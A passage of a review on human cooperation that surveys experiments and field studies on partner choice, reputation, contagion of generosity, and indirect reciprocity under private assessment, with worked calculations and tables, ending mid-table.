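However, this evidence comes from only 94 games and 108 people, who played about 21 games each on average, so many of them must have been very familiar with the game. Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions and allowed for experience in their analysis, but that doesn't show how inexperienced players would behave.

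The experimenters decided who could change partners, so the extra cooperation compared with fixed networks must come from the freedom to choose. Within each game, cooperators sought each other out, but defection also spread by influence from player to player towards the end. Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns the freedom to choose, and cooperators may be found together for other reasons. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, the evidence is against partner choice as the explanation for this clustering.

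It is also unclear whether partner choice makes selfish people cooperate or mainly lets generous people find each other. The collapse in cooperation in the final rounds suggests that many of Wang and colleagues' players had been cooperating to keep their partners. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, expected the second effect to matter more. They classified participants as egoistic or prosocial, then placed them in networks of a single type or an even mix. As the title indicates, prosocial participants changed how the networks developed and made cooperation more likely. Both effects may well be real, and the strategic one may depend on how long people expect the game to last.

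### Reputation or just the freedom to leave?

Players in Wang and colleagues' experiment could always see how everybody had behaved, so the experiment couldn't show how much that knowledge mattered. In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) varied whether players had that knowledge and whether they knew who was connected to whom in the whole group, which gave four conditions. According to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*, 364 people took part online, alternately forming links and playing a public goods game.

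Cooperation was almost twice as high when players knew everyone's past actions as when they knew only those of their immediate connections. The networks also became dense and clustered, with very cooperative people at their hubs. Knowing the whole network changed who cooperated with whom, but not the overall level of cooperation. When players knew both the network and everyone's past actions, cooperators formed their own community, where they cooperated more and earned more from each other than members of the less cooperative community did.

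*Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment that varied how much of each other's past behaviour players could see. The 243 participants played in groups of 17 to 25 for 25 rounds, without knowing the number of rounds in advance. After each round they could break any of their links and propose up to five new ones. Depending on the session, they saw the last one, three or five actions of every participant, or none. Those who saw none knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated but not which ones. Players who could see past actions relied on them to decide which links to cut, propose and accept. They judged others by a combination of their latest action and their average over the visible past.

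A much larger experiment, with 2,675 participants, seems to contradict this. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* compared fixed and changing networks in which players had reputational information about everyone, some others, or no one. It concluded that reputations mattered for choosing partners, but that changes in ties alone drove the level of cooperation. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a 2021 review, therefore accepts that reputational information may not be necessary.

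*Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), a reply from the researchers who ran the 2015 laboratory experiment, disputes this. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reputation. Someone whose partner has just defected can decide whom to drop without a public record, but must know which partner it was. Players therefore need reputation to leave the right person if the term includes such first-hand knowledge, but may be able to do without it if the term covers only what people learn about strangers.

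The calculation at the start of this section suggests that first-hand experience is enough if a defector who loses a partner takes a while to find another. If defectors can easily find new partners, people need to recognise them before the first betrayal, so strangers' records should matter. This might reconcile the two sets of results, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

Reputation can also do little to increase cooperation when people cannot choose their partners. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played repeated two-person prisoner's dilemmas in groups of six. Some learned only the outcomes of their own games, while others learned the outcomes of every game in their group. The extra information did not increase cooperation. In Gallo and Yan's experiment, people could act on such information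 by leaving their partners, which may be why it had much more effect there.

### Where partner choice breaks down

In most of these experiments a computer kept an accurate record of what everyone had done. Real reputations are often vague, and people have an incentive to fake them. If a defector can pass for a cooperator with probability $f$, then $1-f$ takes the place of $q$ in the condition above, and cooperation is stable only if

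$$f < 1-\frac{c}{b}.$$

With $b=5$ and $c=1$, cooperation could survive even if defectors deceived prospective partners almost 80% of the time. With $b=2$, as in Roberts's simulations, the limit is 50%. These limits are generous because the calculation assumes that people always recognise cooperators and that deceived partners leave after one round.

Experiments also suggest that reputations needn't be perfect. *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (2016) reports online experiments in which players saw ambiguous reputations instead of complete histories. These reputations still promoted cooperation when players could use them to select partners. But people learn little from an excellent reputation if anyone can have one. In *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020) studied what could keep reputations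 credible and found an advantage in making them scarce.

Records may also cost something to obtain. *Know Thy Neighbor*, an experiment on changing networks, found that costly information can hurt cooperation. The person who checks a stranger's record bears the cost, but everyone benefits if the check keeps defectors out. People therefore have a reason to leave the checking to others, which makes checking itself a public goods problem.

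Choosing partners by reputation also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In Roberts's model, donors look for recipients with positive scores. A newcomer's score is zero, so newcomers usually have to help somebody before anyone helps them. They can do so because any player may give to anyone. But when both sides must agree to a partnership, someone without a record may never get the chance to earn one. Scores that add up all past good deeds make this worse, because newcomers then compete with people who have had years to build theirs. Giving older deeds less weight would narrow the gap.

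Partner choice can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong, because people judge potential partners by whatever they take to be a sign of a good one, whether or not it relates to cooperation. The cooperators in Gallo and Yan's experiment cut ties with people who had behaved badly. In *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks* (2015), the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, Gallo warned that the same pattern would be undesirable if people separated over something neutral, such as an accent.

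Too much freedom to change partners may also harm cooperation. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* reports that cooperation among 1,529 people in 90 online networks was highest at intermediate rates of rewiring. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that more opportunities to change partners never reduced cooperation, although the benefit levelled off. This is possibly because new links in their experiment required consent and everyone's recent behaviour was visible, so defectors had trouble replacing the partners they lost. Where defectors can easily find new partners, faster rewiring helps them as well as cooperators.

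Partner choice might undermine reputation. News about people often travels along social ties, and someone who drops a defector may also lose touch with the people who know the defector best. A defector who moves to a distant part of the network escapes their bad reputation, whereas in a fixed network they would remain among people who had heard about them. Corten, Cook and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperation and Reputation in Dynamic Networks*, pointed out that researchers had mostly studied the two mechanisms separately, although many social situations involve both, and designed an experiment to test them together. The experiments with the strongest results, including Wang and colleagues' and Gallo and Yan's, avoid the problem because the computer shows each player's record to the whole group, however often that player changes partners.

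## Laboratory experiments on the contagion of cooperation

Similarity between people who choose their partners is weak evidence that cooperation is contagious. Experiments in which people can't choose whom they meet provide better evidence.

### Why similar friends don't prove contagion

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine that Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian follows. Joey may have inspired Ian, which would be contagion. Or a shared love of thrills may have made them friends and also led them both to jump, which would be homophily. Or the bridge may be collapsing, giving both the same good reason to jump. Holding Joey back would tend to keep Ian on the bridge only if contagion is at work.

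Homophily is hard to rule out even if researchers know what everybody did and when. Suppose half the population gives to others on 80% of days and the other half on 20% of days. Friends are of the same type in 80% of cases, and nobody influences anybody. Someone whose friend gave yesterday then has a 61% chance of giving today, compared with 39% for someone whose friend didn't. Controlling for people's own past behaviour doesn't remove this gap. Among those who gave yesterday themselves, the chances are 74% and 59%. One day's behaviour is an imperfect guide to a person's type, so the friend's behaviour still provides information about it.

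Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and how they behave, observation alone can't separate contagion from homophily without strong assumptions. Researchers would need to record everything that links the trait to friendship, or everything that links it to behaviour. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) considers it highly unlikely that existing network data are rich enough for this.

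The best-known dispute concerns obesity. From 2007, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler argued that obesity, happiness and other traits spread through social networks as far as a friend's friend's friend ("three degrees of separation"). Their data came from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American health study whose participants each named a close friend. When a participant named a friend who didn't name them back, the participant's risk of obesity was 57% higher if that friend became obese. When only the friend had named the participant, the risk was 13% higher. Christakis and Fowler reasoned that shared surroundings would have affected both cases equally, so the difference pointed to influence.

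Lyons (2011), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, objected that the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence intervals overlapped (6% to 123% and about −28% to 68%). Shalizi and Thomas also simulated a population without influence and still found a similar asymmetry. The three degrees of influence are doubtful too, because most participants named only one friend, so two people who seem to be two or three steps apart in the data may be friends. Lyons accepted that traits might spread as Christakis and Fowler claimed, but concluded that their studies didn't show it.

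### Following a contribution from stranger to stranger

Random grouping removes both problems. If experimenters assign people to groups at random, generous people are no more likely than others to meet generous partners. Fowler and Christakis relied on random grouping in their 2010 paper, which reanalysed experiments that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002.

In those experiments, 240 people played six periods of the four-player public goods game with 20 units each. After each period they saw what the others in their group had given, then moved to a new group of people they hadn't played with before. Everyone was anonymous and nobody knew a new partner's record, so players couldn't reciprocate directly or build reputations. In one version, players could also pay to punish members of their group, and each unit they spent cost the target three.

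Suppose Dana and Carl are in the same group in period 1, and Carl and Ann are in the same group in period 2. If Dana's generosity in period 1 makes Ann more generous in period 3, the effect must have come through Carl, because Ann has never met Dana or seen what she gave. The table shows how much more a player gave for each extra unit contributed by someone at a given distance, after Fowler and Christakis controlled for the player's own earlier contribution.

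| Distance | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **One step (Dana to Carl)** | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| **Two steps (Dana to Ann)** | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| **Three steps** | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.06 |

The effects also lasted. In the game without punishment, one extra unit from Dana raised Carl's contributions by 0.19, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.17 units over the next four periods. Three people saw Dana's contribution, and each then met three others, so nine people were two steps away from her. The effect on those nine was significant in two periods, at 0.07 units each time. Fowler and Christakis added up the significant effects:

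$$3\times(0.19+0.15+0.08+0.17)+9\times(0.07+0.07)=1.77+1.26\approx 3.$$

This is the basis of their claim that the network triples each additional contribution. They get the same total for the game with punishment. (The article gives one of the two-step effects in that game as 0.14, but Fowler and Christakis's supplementary table has 0.04, which fits the total.)

Despite the tripling, contributions in the game without punishment fell over the six periods, and low contributions spread as well as high ones. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports from 134 Honduran villages that this kind of influence can also lead some groups to lasting high cooperation and others to lasting low cooperation. In the cascade, Dana lost 0.6 units by giving one, and she never again met the three people she had influenced directly. The benefits went to the people they met next,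 as with gratitude in the models of upstream reciprocity.

The figure of three is also too high if it refers to the change in units that players actually gave. Many players gave exactly 0 or 20 units, the least and most allowed, and the statistical method estimates what they would have given without those limits.

### Do the steps add up?

If Dana affects Ann only through Carl, the two-step effect should be the product of the two single-step effects, as Fowler and Christakis also describe it. That product is $0.19\times0.19=0.036$, about half the measured 0.07. Chance could explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the two-step effect runs from 0.03 to 0.10.

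In a separate test of the chain, Fowler and Christakis estimated the steps at 0.28 and 0.24, whose product does match 0.07. Dana's effect on Ann also became insignificant once they controlled for what Carl had given, as expected if it passed through him. But they didn't control for Carl's own earlier contribution when they estimated Dana's effect on him at 0.28. Players moved between groups within a limited pool, and some pools may have been more generous than others. In a generous pool, Dana and Carl would both give more even if neither influenced the other.

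The one-step effect holds up well against this objection. It fell only to 0.17 when Fowler and Christakis controlled for all fixed differences between players, and therefore between pools. They did not report the same check for the two-step effect.

The evidence for contagion at the third step is much less convincing. In the game with punishment, a chain of three steps should have an effect of about $0.18^3\approx0.006$, but the measured effect is ten times as large and no smaller than the effect at two steps. Several chains may have linked the same two players, which would raise the expected effect, but probably not tenfold. The game without punishment showed no significant effect at the third step. This experiment is therefore good evidence for contagion at one step, weaker evidence at two, and poor evidence at three.

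### Planted players on fixed networks

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts tested contagion among people who kept the same neighbours. They ran 113 experiments online, most of them with 24 players who each had five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players had 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a pool shared with their neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had given.

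Forty of the experiments were preliminary checks. In one set, Suri and Watts repeated the standard game with groups of four and got results very close to Fehr and Gächter's, so the online players seem to have behaved much like those in the laboratory.

The next 23 experiments compared five networks. At one extreme, players formed four separate groups of six in which everyone was linked to everyone else. At the other, the ties were random, and only 9% of the possible ties between a player's neighbours existed. Players couldn't tell the networks apart, since each saw only five neighbours. Contributions declined in much the same way in all five networks, and the shape of the network had no significant effect in any round. If cooperators who know each other reinforce each other's behaviour, contributions should have held up better in the tightly knit groups. With only three to eight experiments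 per network, however, Suri and Watts could have missed a moderate effect.

Researchers planted four computer players in each network without telling the human players. In 30 experiments, the planted players gave either everything or nothing in every round, and nearly every human player was connected to exactly one of them. The human players gave more when the planted players gave everything and less when the planted players gave nothing, so the humans were conditional cooperators. Tight clusters didn't favour cooperation, because they made neighbours' contributions more alike whether those contributions were high or low.

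In the last 20 experiments, the planted players gave everything and were placed in two adjacent pairs, so that some people were two steps away from them. Those people gave slightly less than people in the same positions without planted players, so generosity did not seem to spread through the people in between. People with two planted neighbours gave less than people with one, though more than people with none. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free ride.

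### What could explain the difference

The two studies agree that people respond to those whose contributions they see, but disagree about whether the effect spreads further. Suri and Watts argue that Fowler and Christakis measured something other than distance in a network. Each player in the reanalysed experiments changes partners every period, so a chain of influence depends partly on people carrying their earlier behaviour into a new group. Carl did this, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Ann had never met Dana.

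A more important difference may be whether people could keep exploiting a generous person. On a fixed network, someone with a generous neighbour can expect them to give again, and can profit by giving less. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, the generous person was gone by the next period, so nobody could exploit them further, but their example might still have changed what people expected of others or thought appropriate. The opportunity to exploit generous neighbours would also explain why a second planted neighbour reduced contributions.

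The two-step effect may also have been too small for Suri and Watts to detect. If a planted player gave 5 points more than the person they replaced, Fowler and Christakis's rates imply that a direct neighbour would give about 1 point more, and someone two steps away about 0.35 points more. Contributions varied considerably between experiments, so 20 experiments could easily miss a two-step effect of that size, although it should be larger for players connected to the planted ones through several people. Fowler and Christakis had more than 8,000 observations at two steps, but Suri and Watts controlled what the planted players gave, so differences between groups of participants can't account for their one-step result.

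### Does selfishness spread more easily?

Jordan, Rand and colleagues looked at cooperation and defection separately in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013). They reanalysed the 2011 experiment by Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, leaving out the shuffled networks. Players either paid 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or did nothing. Where players could change their ties, the experimenters picked 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round and let one member of each pair make or break the tie.

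Jordan and colleagues examined how the share of cooperating neighbours affected a player's next move. Converted into odds, their estimates compare players whose neighbours all behaved one way with players whose neighbours all behaved the other way:

| Network | Odds that a defector switches to cooperation, all neighbours cooperating | Odds that a cooperator switches to defection, all neighbours defecting |
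|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | 2.2 times as high | 10 times as high |
| **10% of pairs can change** | 4.5 times as high | 38 times as high |
| **30% of pairs can change** | 4.4 times as high | 13 times as high |

Cooperation and defection both spread in all three networks, but defectors influenced cooperators more than cooperators influenced defectors. Jordan and colleagues didn't directly test the size of this gap. In three earlier experiments on fixed networks, only defection spread. Players in those experiments, unlike players in the 2011 experiment, could see their neighbours' earnings. Seeing that defectors earned more may have discouraged them from copying cooperators.

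In the network where 30% of pairs could change their ties, cooperation became contagious only from about the fifth round. Until then, players had been forming many new ties, and defectors often started cooperating whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues think these defectors wanted to attract new partners. In support of this, players who had just gained more partners paid less attention to their neighbours' behaviour. Contagion was therefore weakest when players were choosing partners most actively, even though this network had the most cooperation overall.

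Defection was contagious from the start. Jordan and colleagues suggest that cooperators had few chances to cut ties with defectors, so they retaliated by defecting themselves.

Random assignment fully rules out bias from partner choice only in the fixed network. In the other networks, a defector who was about to start cooperating might also have sought out cooperators, which would look like contagion. But the fixed network shows the same asymmetry, so partner choice can't be its only cause.

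### Receiving help and watching it

In a public goods game, people benefit from the generosity they see, so they may be responding to the benefit or to the example. Tsvetkova and Macy (2014), in *The Social Contagion of Generosity*, separated the two. They invited people online to a short task that paid $1 or $2 plus a $1 bonus. Participants could give up the bonus so that a randomly chosen stranger from their group of 150 would be invited to the same task on the same terms.

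The experimenters invited some participants directly, while others were invited because a stranger had given up a bonus. The money was the same for both, and the instructions differed only in one sentence telling the latter about the stranger's donation. Some participants also saw a list of all the donations others in their group had made so far.

Tsvetkova and Macy analysed 1,070 decisions by 518 people, who donated 68% of the time. Among those who couldn't see the list of donations, receiving a stranger's donation made the odds of donating seven times as high ($p=0.030$). Receiving more donations had no additional effect. Seeing others' donations also increased giving at first. Among people whom the experimenters had invited, seeing up to 75 donations made the odds of donating 11 times as high as seeing no list ($p=0.043$).

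After more than 75 donations, watching no longer had a significant effect. Donations declined among people the experimenters had invited, but not among those who owed their place to a stranger, and this difference was significant. Tsvetkova and Macy compare the decline to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help if they think others will. People who have received help seem to feel obliged to help whether or not their contribution is needed.

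These odds make the effects look larger than they were, since receiving a donation only slightly raised the share of people who donated. Of the 327 people who decided more than once, only 47 changed their decision, so the estimates depend heavily on a few people. Most of the $p$-values are also close to 0.05. The experiment is a good demonstration that receiving and watching can have different effects, but its estimates of the size of those effects are very uncertain.

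### Meta-analyses and replications

In *Prosocial modeling*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2020) combined 88 studies, with 25,354 participants in total, that tested whether people help more after seeing someone else help. They found a moderate effect of 0.45 standard deviations. If helping follows a bell curve, about two thirds of people who have seen a helpful example would help more than the average person who hasn't. The true effect may be smaller because, as Jung and colleagues discuss, studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

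The effect was larger when participants could help the person who had set the example than when they could help only a third party, so part of the effect may be a reward for good behaviour, as in indirect reciprocity, rather than contagion. It was also larger when the example had benefited someone else rather than the participants themselves. This suggests that seeing help given can influence people at least as much as receiving it, whereas in Tsvetkova and Macy's experiment it had less influence once donations became common.

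The meta-analysis covers the behaviour of people who saw the example, so it supports only the first step of a cascade. *Ripples in the pond* (2022) describes the evidence that people pass on help as consistent but the evidence that they pass on cooperation in social dilemmas as uncertain, citing Fowler and Christakis on one side and Suri and Watts on the other. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) rebuilt the Fowler–Christakis design with language-model agents, but the effects appeared before the agents had seen each other's contributions, so the results don't show that cooperation spread.

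Culture may also affect how readily people pass on help. Ma, Velasco and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analytic investigation into the pay-it-forward phenomenon*, combined a meta-analysis with four experiments and found that people with a collectivistic orientation were more likely to pay help forward than people with an individualistic one. Social distance between the people involved also mattered less to those with a collectivistic orientation.

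The evidence that people pass on bad treatment more readily than good is weaker than it once seemed. Gray, Ward and Norton, in *Paying It Forward*, ran five experiments in which participants received a greedy, equal or generous share of money or work from one stranger and then divided something with another. They passed on greed more than generosity, which Gray and colleagues attributed to negative feelings. But the *Paying it forward* entry in FORRT's database of replications lists only one attempt to repeat this work, from 2023, and it failed. *Individuals reciprocate negative actions revealing negative upstream reciprocity* reports that people pass on harm to third parties, but this doesn't establish that harm spreads more easily than help.

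## Why cooperators live together among the Hadza

The Hadza of northern Tanzania are a good population for testing why cooperators end up together outside the laboratory. About 1,000 people identify as Hadza, and 200 to 300 of them still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. They live in camps of about 30 people, usually several unrelated families, and share food, work and childcare. Camps move every four to eight weeks, and anyone can leave for another camp. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports an average of six changes of camp a year, so people have many chances to choose whom they live with.

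### Honey in 17 camps

*Social Networks and Cooperation in Hunter-Gatherers* (Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues, 2012) describes a public goods game that 205 Hadza adults in 17 camps played with honey. Each person received four straws filled with honey and decided in private how many to put in a box. The researchers added three straws for every one in the box, then divided the total equally among the camp's players. In a camp with 12 players, someone who gave a straw got a third of a straw back, while the camp as a whole gained three. On average, people gave slightly more than half their honey.

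Apicella and colleagues mapped social ties in two ways. They showed people photographs of Hadza adults and asked which people of their own sex they would like to live with after the current camp ended. They also gave everyone three more honey sticks to pass on anonymously to other adults in the camp. This produced 1,263 ties to preferred campmates and 426 gift ties.

To test whether cooperators clustered, the researchers reshuffled the donations among all the players 1,000 times while keeping the camps the same. Actual donations varied more between camps and less within them than the reshuffled donations did ($p=0.01$ for both). People with social ties also tended to give similar amounts. For each extra stick a person gave, the people they wanted as campmates gave 0.13 more, their gift partners gave 0.21 more, and the gift partners of their gift partners gave 0.15 more.

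That last figure is too large to be explained only by influence passing from one gift partner to the next, which would give about $0.21\times0.21=0.04$. Gifts never left the camp, so a friend's friend was also a campmate, and anything that affected the whole camp would have made friends of friends alike.

Generous people were no more popular than others. This is hard to reconcile with partner choice, because people could name anyone they wanted as a campmate, without that person's consent. If everyone wanted to live with cooperators, defectors should have named them too. But people tended to name those who gave about as much as they themselves did, even after Apicella and colleagues controlled for camp, kinship and distance. They left two explanations open. Cooperators may prefer each other and leave defectors to live with whoever remains, or people may influence how much those around them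 cooperate.

### Following people from camp to camp

Researchers can separate these explanations only by visiting more than once. In *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change and Mixing* (2018), Kristopher Smith and colleagues combined the 2010 data from the first study with three more waves of the same game, in 2013, 2014 and 2016. The four waves covered 56 camps and 383 people, 137 of whom played in more than one wave. Smith's dissertation, *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* (2019), gives the details.

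Cooperators clustered in the same camps in all four waves. Differences between camps made up 26%, 33%, 24% and 39% of the variation in giving, more than reshuffling people among camps would produce. Yet on average, only 22% of a person's campmates in one wave were still living with them in the next.

If fixed types had sorted themselves into camps, three things should have been true:

| Prediction | Result |
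|---|---|
| **People who gave more in one wave give more in the next** | No relationship (0.00 sticks more for each extra stick) |
| **People who gave similar amounts are more likely to live together later** | Odds 1.01 times as high for each stick closer, not significant |
| **Generous people keep more of their campmates** | They kept slightly fewer, not significant ($p=0.057$) |

The second test used about 21,000 observations of pairs and was sensitive enough to detect other influences. For example, the odds of living together were 44% higher for pairs who had lived together in the previous wave.

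The first result is the strongest evidence against sorting by type. If sorting caused all the clustering, people's types would have to explain at least as much of the variation in giving as camps do. Random camps of ten people would explain about 10% of the variation, so the real camps explain roughly 15% to 30% beyond chance. A person's giving in one wave should then have predicted their giving in the next with a slope of at least 0.15 to 0.3. The measured slope was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to 0.18. Sorting by fixed type is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although 143 repeat observations are too few to rule out a weak version of it. The noise in measuring character with a single game doesn't explain the zero slope, because it would have hidden the clustering too.

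The behaviour of current campmates did predict giving. A person gave about half a stick more for each extra stick that the others in the camp gave on average, and this hardly changed when Smith and colleagues took the person's own past giving into account. They see this as consistent with social norms, cultural learning and reciprocity.

On its own, though, this result does little more than describe the clustering again, since anyone in a generous camp has generous campmates, whatever made the camp generous. The case for influence depends on the failure of the other predictions, which is evidence only against sorting by lasting traits. People might still choose campmates by how they are behaving at the time. The panel data would not show this, because the waves were one to three years apart, long enough for a typical person to have changed camps between 6 and 18 times.

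Shared conditions might also explain why giving clustered by camp. In 2013, 76 of the players also gambled honey sticks on an even chance of doubling or losing them. Willingness to gamble clustered by camp too, and people who gambled more tended to give more. Some camps may recently have had better luck finding food than others. Giving still clustered by camp after Smith controlled for gambling, but only slightly more than chance could explain. Camps accounted for 28% of the remaining variation, and chance alone could have produced up to 26%.

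Unlike in daily life, nobody in the game could see what anyone else gave. Hadza norms of sharing are strong, but people sometimes bring meat into camp after dark to avoid sharing it. Someone who shares meat when others are watching may keep honey when they aren't. The game might therefore miss stable differences in how people behave in public, or create differences that don't matter in public.

### Stable camps among the Agta

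Research on the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines, suggests that a camp's stability could affect how cooperative it is. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Daniel Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) had 290 adults in 18 camps play a sharing game. Each player saw photographs of themselves and up to ten campmates, and received one token fewer than there were photographs, so somebody had to go without. Each token was worth a small cup of rice. Players kept 63% of the rice on average, but camp averages ranged from 27% to 100%. Differences between camps accounted for 43% of the variation in how much players kept.

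For 11 of the camps, the researchers also recorded how much the membership changed between visits. In their model, a camp whose membership never changed would give 68 percentage points more of its rice than one whose membership changed completely. Stable camps also took less in a second game, in which players could take other people's rice.

Direct reciprocity predicts this, and records of real food-sharing in six camps also support the theory. In three of the camps, households clearly returned each other's gifts of food, and those camps were on average about twice as stable as the other three. People in the three stable camps also gave more in the game, which suggests that their giving in the game reflected how they shared food in daily life.

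Cause and effect are hard to separate with only 11 camps. Stable camps were mostly closer to town, and the two factors were so strongly correlated that Daniel Smith and colleagues couldn't include both in their model. They think schools, churches, health care and paid work near towns encourage people to settle, and that settling then encourages reciprocity. But reciprocity could also make camps stable, because people may stay in camps where others share and leave those where they don't, which would be partner choice.

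In *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children*, Major-Smith, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) gave 179 children aged 3 to 18 five sweets each to keep or give away. Children in the camp with the most generous adults gave away about two more sweets than children in the camp with the least generous adults. In one camp where no adult had shared any rice, none of the nine children shared a sweet.

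However, parents' generosity did not predict how much their own children gave. It should have if generous families had sorted themselves into the same camps and passed their generosity on. Young children are also unlikely to have sorted themselves, since they don't usually decide where their family lives. Something about the camp must have mattered, but Major-Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether children learned from the adults around them or responded to the same conditions as those adults.

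### Do people want generous campmates?

Partner choice also requires people to favour cooperators, but within Agta camps they did the opposite. In *A Friend in Need is a Friend Indeed*, Daniel Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2018) found that players in the sharing game gave rice more often to campmates who gave little. They did not favour people who gave about as much as the players themselves did. People in greater need, especially older people, were more likely to receive rice. About a quarter of the reasons players gave for their choices concerned need, and only 8% mentioned personal qualities such as kindness or generosity. But choosing who gets rice is different from choosing whom to live with, and someone may help a needy neighbour without wanting to follow them to the next camp.

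In 2016, Kristopher Smith asked 92 Hadza in 12 camps to rank their campmates on several traits and as future campmates. They only slightly preferred those they considered generous. In the largest camp, the person someone ranked as most generous could expect to place only 1.2 ranks higher, out of 11, as a future campmate than the person they ranked as least generous. For men, a reputation as a good hunter seemed to matter more than generosity, though the difference was uncertain. Popular campmates did not have more surviving children. Smith concluded that choosing cooperative partners was unlikely to have played a major role in the evolution of human cooperation.

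Later data make that conclusion look too strong. In *Partner choice in human evolution* (2020), Smith and Apicella added rankings from 2019 and found that the preference for generous campmates had grown and was now stronger than the preference for good foragers. They also found hints that the preference for generosity was stronger among Hadza who had been to school, had a job or lived in a village. In *Hadza hunter–gatherers with greater exposure to other cultures share more with generous campmates* (2022), Smith, Mabulla and Apicella found a similar pattern in behaviour, as Hadza with more of this exposure favoured generous campmates more when they shared resources.

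They argue that choosing generous partners is worthwhile only where people differ in how willing they are to share. If strong norms make everyone in a camp share, a good hunter is a better partner than a generous one. People who have dealt with outsiders, who don't follow those norms, have more reason to care about generosity. This fits the Hadza data reasonably well, but not every foraging society follows the same pattern. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* describes research on the Martu of Australia, which found that people who share more of their catch get more hunting partners, but the best hunters do not.

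Even a strong preference for generous campmates would do little to bring generous people together if nobody agreed on who they were. The Hadza barely agreed in the 2016 rankings. Smith estimated that in a camp of eight adults, two people's rankings of their campmates' generosity would have a correlation of about 0.03, compared with 0.23 for hunting ability. Smith takes the disagreement as a sign that people's generosity changes too much for a reputation to form. But campmates could also disagree about a person because that person is reliably generous to some of them and mean to others.

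## Private opinions, unjustified defection and judging from the other's viewpoint

The Hadza barely agreed on which of their campmates were generous. The classic models of reputation rule out such disagreement by assuming that everyone shares the same opinions (public assessment). Under private assessment, each person forms their own opinions of who is good and who is bad from what they happened to see, so two people can apply the same assessment rule to the same act and reach opposite verdicts.

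### One misperception under stern judging

Suppose Carl and Dana both use stern judging, which approves of helping the good and refusing the bad, and condemns the reverse. They watch Ann, Bob and Eli, and at first they consider all three good. Then Carl makes one mistake:

| Encounter | Carl's verdict | Dana's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob helps Eli, but Carl thinks he refused** | Bob is bad | Bob is good |
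| **Ann helps Bob** | Ann is bad, because she helped a bad person | Ann is good |
| **Eli refuses to help Ann** | Eli is good, because he refused a bad person | Eli is bad, because he refused a good person |

Carl and Dana saw the last two encounters correctly, yet they now disagree about everyone. If Eli had helped Ann, they would still disagree about him, but with their opinions of him swapped. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, whatever the donor does. If they agree about the recipient, only a new mistake by one of them can make them disagree about the donor.

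A single dispute usually disappears, because a disputed person who next meets an undisputed recipient becomes undisputed too. In a group of $N$ people, the dispute has a $1/N$ chance of spreading to everyone if no other mistake follows. But in practice mistakes keep coming. Let $d_t$ be the share of people about whom Carl and Dana disagree after everyone has been a donor $t$ times, and let $m$ be the probability that exactly one of them misperceives an act. Then

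$$d_{t+1} = (1-m)\,d_t + m\,(1-d_t),$$

which is the equation that described tit for tat with errors, and it again leads to one half. If each observer misperceives 2% of acts, $m$ is about 3.9%. Carl and Dana then disagree about 28% of people after everyone has been a donor ten times, and about 46% after thirty. In the long run their lists match no better than two series of coin tosses.

*We both think you did wrong* (2023) points out that a disagreement about a recipient can also damage the donor's reputation and cause further disagreements. If Ann refuses to help someone she considers bad but Dana considers good, Dana will see an unjustified defection and may refuse to help Ann in turn.

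*Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) was an early theoretical study of this problem. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) reports that stern judging is often the most favourable rule for cooperation in models with public assessment, but highly inefficient in most models with private assessment.

### How the leading eight fare

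*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested the leading eight, the rules that sustain nearly full cooperation when reputations are public. Each simulated group had 90 players. A third followed one of the eight rules, a third helped everyone and a third helped nobody. Each player had a 90% chance of seeing any interaction and misperceived 5% of what they saw.

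The second and third columns of the table show two of the verdicts on which the eight rules differ. The last three columns show the share of each type that the rule's followers considered good, averaged over the second half of two million interactions.

| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Followers | Unconditional helpers | Defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
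| **L1, standing** | good | bad | 88.4% | 96.7% | 7.5% |
| **L7, staying** | good | bad | 86.4% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| **L3, simple standing** | good | good | 89.8% | 96.4% | 30.8% |
| **L4** | good | good | 87.4% | 95.1% | 30.9% |
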